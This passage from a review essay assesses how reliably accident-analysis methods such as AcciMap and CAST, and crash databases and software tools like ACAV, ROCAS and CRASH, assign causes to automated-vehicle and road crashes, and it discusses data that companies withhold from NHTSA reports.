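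Another remedy is a shared list of factors. Natassia Goode, Paul Salmon and colleagues tested one for outdoor activities in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*. When analysts had to choose among the specific factors, agreement averaged 58.5 per cent in the first round and 64.1 per cent in the second. Their choices matched a reference answer 67.6 per cent of the time in the first round and 70.8 per cent in the second. These figures rose to 73.9 and 75.3 per cent when analysts only had to choose the right part of the system. The researchers concluded that the scheme did not yet meet the requirements for reliability and validity.

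A longer list of factors can make analysis less reliable. For a doctoral thesis, Igene (2021) built a list of factors for health care, expecting it to make AcciMap more reliable. Health service staff and safety experts used AcciMap with and without the list to analyse a hospital patient's antibiotic overdose. Reliability and validity were both lower with the list, particularly for the contributory factors and the recommendations. The groups were very small, so chance may explain some of this, but a longer list also contains more near-synonyms for analysts to disagree about.

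Working in teams may help more than working from longer lists. Cornelissen, McClure and colleagues tested a different method in *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram* and found that individuals did only averagely well, but that pooling their results into one group model improved both reliability and validity. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on AcciMap or CAST. Pooling everyone's factors would also pool their mistakes, so the group has to discuss the factors and discard some.

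### The nuclear regulator's trial

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's trial of CAST is sometimes useful evidence for the method, but it did not test whether analysts agree. In *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) describe how the commission invited more than 60 staff to a series of seminars and workshops. Those who came included inspectors, engineers and risk analysts, and ranged from summer hires to people with more than 20 years' experience.

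The seminars ended with an exercise in which five randomly chosen groups analysed a fictional accident assembled from real incidents. In the workshops, groups of two to five people applied CAST to two real events and compared their findings with the official reports and corrective actions. Participants said the official reports had left out most of what they had found with CAST, including the reasons for people's unsafe actions, wrong assumptions by engineers and operators, and management factors. Everyone who answered the survey said they had understood the material and that the commission would benefit from CAST.

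The trial is fairly good evidence that technical staff can learn the basics of CAST quickly, at least with an expert on hand. About a third of the participants missed some sessions, and those who attended every session had no serious difficulty. Thomas and colleagues add that participants would need further training to become skilled analysts.

It also shows that CAST prompts people to raise more possible causes. The trial could not count false alarms, though, because nobody went back to the plants to check whether the additional causes had contributed. No comparison group spent the same time on the same events using a traditional method, so some of the extra findings may have come from new people taking another look. One participant asked for a "blank slate" example to compare CAST with current methods.

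The trial could not have measured agreement properly because the facilitator reviewed every group's results with all the groups after each step, so no group was working independently by the second step. Thomas and colleagues report that teams of about four or more people produced the most consistent results, but they give no score for consistency. Their observation fits the finding about pooled analyses and supports Leveson's advice to use mixed teams, but it is weak evidence of how closely two such teams would agree if they worked separately.

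### Whether different diagrams lead to similar recommendations

Supporters of these methods can reply that agreement between analysts is the wrong test. Rasmussen and Svedung called the AcciMap a conversation piece, and an analyst who uses it to decide whom to interview next loses little if a colleague would have drawn it differently. Even the researchers who tested reliability note that AcciMap and CAST model how parts of a system interact, and that tests of reliability and validity are better suited to methods that measure a single thing. On this view, two diagrams can have different boxes and arrows and still lead a company to fix the same problems.

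The first half of the reply is reasonable if someone checks the leads. If two CAST analysts ask an operator different questions, the answers will show which questions were worth asking. Most published analyses of automated-vehicle crashes get no such check, because researchers based them on finished reports.

The second half is a factual claim, and there is little evidence for it. The Scottish teams' recommendations partly overlapped, as did the factors they identified. In the *Sewol* comparison, the STAMP analyses led to a wider range of recommendations at several levels, while the AcciMap analyses concentrated on the system as a whole. The conference version of that study found that each set of recommendations reflected "the focus and knowledge of the analyst". Branford found that some unavoidable differences between maps could change the outcome. Underwood and Waterson did not write recommendations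 for Grayrigg, and the workshops on the Tempe crash stopped before that stage.

*Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators using a common methodology*, by Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway, starts from the opposite premise, that the value of recommendations depends on the causal analysis behind them. The methods are hard to defend without this premise. If analysts drew very different diagrams but made the same recommendations, they probably already knew what to recommend. This seems to have happened with Stanton and colleagues, whose recommendations after the Tempe crash held up better than their AcciMap.

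The Tempe crash is the only one that has been used in a formal test of agreement, so there is no evidence on how well analysts agree about a customer's car with partial automation or a robotaxi with nobody aboard. CASCAD, the version of CAST for automated driving, has not been tested this way either. For a single crash, a company can partly make up for this by having two teams work separately and then argue over their differences. This is expensive, and impractical for counting causes across thousands of crashes, where nobody will read the diagrams and each box is simply added to a total.

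## Crash databases and software that assigns causes

AcciMap and CAST explain one accident at a time. An analyst can use them to show how Uber came to rely on a single unsupervised person, but not how many other companies did the same or how often it ended in a crash. Answering those questions requires records of many crashes in a common form. Such records omit most of the detail about each crash, but they make policy less likely to depend on whichever crash got the longest investigation.

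The main US collection of crash reports on automated vehicles comes from an order that NHTSA issued in June 2021. Named manufacturers and operators must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused an injury or property damage above a threshold. For partial automation, they must report a crash only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA sought to extend the reporting for three more years.

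### NHTSA's review of 1,493 crashes

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's review of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash. Analysts read the company's account of each crash and coded the type of crash, the location, the kind of vehicle, its movement beforehand and whether it had right of way. They also noted whether a safety driver was aboard and whether the system was still engaged at impact.

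Light vehicles accounted for 1,437 of the crashes. Of these, 31 per cent were rear-end collisions and 21 per cent were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. A further 20 per cent were in a group made up mostly of backing crashes. The share of crashes with no safety driver rose from 5 per cent in 2021 to 89 per cent in 2025. The other vehicle hit the automated one in 94 per cent of sideswipes and 95 per cent of backing crashes. In one crash, a robotaxi passenger opened a door into the path of a passing SUV.

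Espeland presents these figures as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims. They don't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers, because the review does not divide crashes by miles driven. The number of driverless crashes rose, but driverless cars were also driving more.

The review explains little about causes either. Its "contributing factors" for frontal crashes are mostly the things the vehicles hit, such as debris, speed bumps, hanging chains and automatic gate arms. In an AcciMap, a chain across a car park would be one box at the lowest level. The analyst would then ask why the software did not detect it, whether the company had tested for chains, and what it had done after earlier collisions with them.

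### Finding causes in simulator recordings

Two research teams have built tools that look for causes inside the driving software. Both tools work on systems with separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning the car's path.

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, describe a tool that analyses recordings of the messages between modules. It first discards the parts of a recording unrelated to the crash. On average this removed 62 per cent of the length and kept 94 per cent of the critical moments. For each remaining moment, it then compares what the software predicted another vehicle would do with what that vehicle did next. If the prediction was right, ACAV checks the car's decision, then its planned speed, and finally whether the car followed the plan.

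In one recording, the car overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had wrongly predicted the path of another vehicle. When it corrected the prediction, it was less than 14 metres from the other vehicle and travelling at 39 km/h. It decided to give way but could not stop. ACAV cut the recording from 17 seconds to 4 and reported the wrong prediction, the overtaking and some skidding.

Sun and colleagues tested ACAV on 110 simulated crashes of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and it found causes in 103 (93.64 per cent). It identified five kinds:

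| Cause | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The software ignored a vehicle that mattered | 26 |
| It predicted the wrong path for another road user | 51 |
| It made a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction | 17 |
| It planned an unsafe speed | 67 |
| The car did not follow the plan, for example because it skidded | 103 |

The last kind appears in all 103 because every simulated crash happened in rain or snow.

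A second test checked ACAV's answers against known causes, which studies of AcciMap and CAST lack. The researchers planted eight faults in Apollo, one at a time, and collected 1,206 crashes. ACAV identified the planted fault in 96.44 per cent of the crashes caused by prediction faults and 85.73 per cent of those caused by planning faults. This is good evidence that it can find the kinds of fault it was built to find. But none of its five categories covers a failure to detect or recognise something, apparently because ACAV relies on the recorded movements being accurate. It would therefore be a poor tool for analysing the Cruise crash, in which the software registered little more than a pedestrian's raised leg.

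ROCAS, the tool that Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe in *ROCAS*, looks for causes by changing things until the accident goes away. In one of their cases, a car made an emergency stop in the middle of a roundabout because a red truck ahead looked a little like a red light. ROCAS works in four steps:

1. It replays the accident in a simulator.
2. It changes the surroundings as little as possible until the accident no longer happens. Removing the red truck prevented the stop, so the truck was the trigger.
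3. It compares the messages between modules in the two runs to find the module that first behaved differently.
4. It puts the original surroundings back and changes that module's settings until the accident disappears again. The software braked if it put the probability of needing to brake above 0.1, and the truck produced a value of about 0.2. Raising the threshold prevented the stop.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated cases of 12 types, taken from earlier studies of Apollo and a research system called LAV. It found both a trigger and a setting for ten of the types. The third step matters because Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours. Three types supplied 116 of the 144 cases, so the results mostly reflect a few patterns.

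Both the truck and the threshold pass the usual test for a cause, since the car would not have stopped without them, but 0.1 was not necessarily a mistake. A low threshold makes false stops more likely and missed red lights less likely, and Uber and Ford made similar choices about false alarms. When another car stopped for a traffic light that did not apply to it, ROCAS's remedy was to raise the threshold to 0.9. A car with that setting might also drive through a red light that it was 80 per cent sure about. The new settings did better than the old ones in 200 further tests, but the researchers made these tests by slightly altering the original cases, so ordinary red lights may have been rare. They say that ROCAS can help to tune settings but not to fix them, and that a person still has to work out why the accident happened.

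Neither tool does well when another vehicle hits the automated car from behind, and ROCAS also fails on impacts from the side. These weaknesses exclude many of the crashes in NHTSA's review. ROCAS also cannot find a faulty module or setting in driving software that consists of a single learned model.

### A language model that reads crash reports

In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to assign causes to real crashes from the text of reports to NHTSA. For each report, they asked the model whether the automated vehicle contributed, whether the main cause was the system, a human or the environment, which subsystem failed, and whether the software reacted late. Each report takes about 30 seconds to process. Across 2,168 reports, CRASH attributed 64 per cent of incidents to failures of perception or planning, nearly all of them perception.

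Five researchers from the team's own group checked 50 cases. In 86 per cent of them, they accepted CRASH's answer on whether the vehicle contributed to the accident. They accepted its answer on the main cause in 76 per cent, but on the failed subsystem in only 46 per cent. An answer counted as right if a single reviewer accepted it. The reviewers read only the same company-written text as the model, so the test measures how well CRASH's reading of a report matches an engineer's and can't show whether it matches what an investigator would find.

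The 64 per cent figure depends on the subsystem question, on which CRASH performed worst. For up to 68 per cent of cases, reviewers thought the report held too little information to identify the subsystem. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that reports often omit details of timing, yet CRASH identified a late reaction in 57 per cent of them. The 64 per cent figure is better treated as a guess about where to look than as a measurement of why automated vehicles crash.

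### The empty levels

The table shows where each tool's answers would go on a six-level AcciMap.

| Level | ACAV | ROCAS | CRASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | None | None | None |
| Regulators and associations | None | None | None |
| Company management | None | None | None |
| Technical and operational management | None | A software setting, but not who chose it or why | None |
| Physical processes and what people did | Wrong predictions, decisions and speeds; skidding | The vehicle or person that triggered the accident | Failures of perception, planning or control; actions of safety drivers and other road users |
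| Equipment and surroundings | None | A building or traffic light that triggered it | Weather, road conditions and hardware faults |

More data would not fill the top three levels, because the tools have no categories for the causes that belong there. If a report stated that the company had recently taken the second person out of its test cars, CRASH would still have to assign the cause to system, human, environment or none. The totals can therefore mislead, and "perception failure" could be used to explain crashes without examining the organisational decisions behind them, as "human error" long has been.

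### Combining 37 AcciMaps

The UK's Road Collision Investigation Project, for which the RAC Foundation had chosen AcciMap, tried to count causes while keeping the method's upper levels. Stanton's *Road Collision Investigation Project* (2022) reports that investigators attached to police forces in three areas of England drew an Actor Map and an AcciMap for each of 37 crashes from 2017 to 2019. Their training used the Tempe crash as an example, but the crashes they analysed were ordinary ones, most often a car hitting a pedestrian.

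Two analysts then sorted the 1,195 actors from all the maps into 256 categories, and the 1,656 decisions, actions and conditions into 19 factors that could appear on any level. Unusually, the project also recorded protective factors, which made a crash less likely or less harmful. Of the 1,656 entries, 593 were protective and 1,063 contributory. The table gives the number of entries in brackets.

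| Level | Contributory entries | Commonest contributory factor | Commonest protective factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| International influences | 76 | Evidence, data and statistics (25) | Legislation and regulation (51) |
| National influences | 45 | Evidence, data and statistics (26) | Public information (15) |
| Central government | 126 | Legislation and regulation (52) | Legislation and regulation (62) |
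| Regulators and associations | 74 | Evidence, data and statistics (28) | Legislation and regulation; public information (27 each) |
| Company management and local government | 117 | Road design, signage and monitoring (36) | Public information (16) |
| Technical and operational management | 82 | Road design, signage and monitoring (29) | Road design, signage and monitoring (9) |
| Driving | 227 | Vehicle control (119) | Vehicle control (6) |
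| Equipment and surroundings | 316 | Road design, signage and monitoring (85) | Road design, signage and monitoring (55) |

Stanton emphasises that almost 60 per cent of the entries lie at levels that ordinary crash investigations seldom examine, above the two lowest. That figure includes protective factors, and the share is 49 per cent among contributory factors alone.

Some of the upper-level entries are also doubtful as causes. One example of a contributory factor, listed under "evidence, data and statistics", is a 13 per cent rise in hospital emergency cases involving drink-driving. That statistic describes a trend, and its absence would not have prevented any particular crash. Another example, that the law does not require tyre-wear indicators, was equally true of every journey that ended safely. Stanton acknowledges that the influence of higher-level factors is much harder to prove.

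The project also pooled the links between factors and found that legislation and regulation had the most influence over the others. This is partly because analysts draw AcciMaps with causes running from government down to the road, so a factor mostly near the top tends to have many outgoing links. The analysis shows how the investigators connected the factors, but it can't predict how many crashes a new law would prevent.

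Agreement was much better than in the Queensland workshops on the Tempe crash. The investigators' AcciMap classifications had a median correlation above 0.8 with their trainer's, and with their own from two months earlier. When a second analyst sorted the contents of five cases into the 19 factors, the two analysts agreed on 90.6 per cent. These figures are encouraging for a small team with the same trainer and a short list of factors, but they don't show that two investigators sent separately to the same crash would produce the same map.

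The 37 cases are not a fair sample of British crashes. Investigators worked back through recently closed files and chose those with the most data, so most were fatal or very serious. Because the individual investigations are confidential, outsiders cannot check the maps behind the totals.

### What automated vehicles would add

Stanton expects both lists to grow with more cases. Crashes of automated vehicles would need several new factors, because analysts using the present 19 would have to put some causes under headings meant for something else. The suggestions below are illustrative and based on the crashes already described.

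| Factor to add | Example | Where it would probably go now |
|---|---|---|
| Software behaviour and settings | Uber's one-second delay before braking | Vehicle design |
| Who or what was driving | Steering by Autopilot near Williston | Vehicle control |
| Limits on where the automation works | Autosteer available on roads with crossing traffic | Vehicle design |
| Monitoring of the person supervising | Uber's unwatched recordings of its safety drivers | Policy |
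| Remote staff and their information | Cruise workers who heard the bumps but could not stop the car | Training |
| Decisions to release software or keep a fleet running | Cruise's three weeks of driverless service after the dragging | Policy |

The best example of the problem is "vehicle control", the most common factor at the driving level, which includes taking a bend too fast. If analysts also used it for software that steers out of a lane, the total would mix human and software driving, and nobody could tell whether one was replacing the other.

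The Actor Map would need to include software developers, map suppliers, fleet operators, remote staff and safety drivers. Investigators would also need the software version and the date of its last change, to tell whether a crash followed an update. The protective factors would be useful because crash databases will not record a crash that a safety driver prevents by taking over in time.

California collects reports of test vehicles leaving automated mode. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), the human driver took over in 86 per cent of the cases reported for 2022 and 2023, sometimes only out of caution. Only 4 per cent of the reports had distinct descriptions of what happened, so analysts have little to classify.

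### Missing and withheld data

Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the agency's order lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the description of the crash. Almost any analyst would want all three fields.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the effect. In Florida and Arizona, other vehicles hit Teslas that had stopped on busy freeways. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* reports that Tesla's filings listed its driver assistance as engaged but blacked out all three fields. The cars may have braked for something that wasn't there, which a CAST analysis would treat as an unsafe action based on a false detection. Or they may have stopped because an ill or sleeping driver didn't respond to their warnings, which the analysis would treat as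 a safety feature working as designed, but in a dangerous place. The two explanations would call for largely different remedies.

Journalists have been matching such filings to news reports of crashes. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026 alone, including four fatal ones that nobody had publicly linked to the technology. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November. These matches show that the system was engaged, but not what it did.

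Withheld descriptions also distort the totals. Silva and colleagues had to drop every report whose description was missing or redacted, which cut their partial-automation cases from 2,582 to 352 but left nearly all the automated-driving cases. Waymo supplied 47 per cent of the final set. The results therefore mostly describe robotaxis and companies that publish their crash descriptions.

Publishing crash descriptions can help a company. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla had been the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every description, and that when it released them, most of the crashes turned out not to be the system's fault. A few were still worrying, and people outside Tesla could not identify them until the descriptions were released.

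Even a complete report would not cover management. The fields that NHTSA requires companies to keep up to date include the car's movement before the crash, the damage, the injuries, the airbags and whether the system was engaged. None of them records who approved the software, whether the company had seen the same problem before, or how it supervised its staff. The company could include these things in the description it writes, but it has little reason to.

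Companies keep the detailed logs and treat data from real accidents as proprietary, which is partly why Feng and colleagues used simulated ones. As a result, researchers have used only simulated crashes to test the tools that examine the software's internal workings, and the system that analyzes reports of real crashes has no access to those workings.

Better logs would solve part of this problem. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) criticises tools that trust logs nobody can verify and name a single culprit. It proposes that machines working together sign every command and store it in a record that reveals tampering. Software then assigns each party a degree of responsibility. If either of two commands would have caused the harm alone, each gets half. The software can also count a supervisor's failure to order a stop. In a test based on real robot accidents, it exactly recovered the responsibility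 built into the test cases. But it can assess only what passes through the recorded channel, so it would miss a manager's decision in a meeting to check fewer recordings.

Databases may be most useful for choosing which crashes to investigate properly. Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, used language models to pick out the unusual crashes in NHTSA's data, which more often involved odd behaviour by other road users, people outside vehicles, or the automation disengaging. In the foreword to Stanton's report, Steve Gooding, the RAC Foundation's director, proposes a similar approach, in which a British investigation branch would study most crashes in themed groups and individually examine those that were large or novel, such as ones involving highly automated vehicles. For those, its investigators would need the power to obtain a company's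 logs and question its managers.
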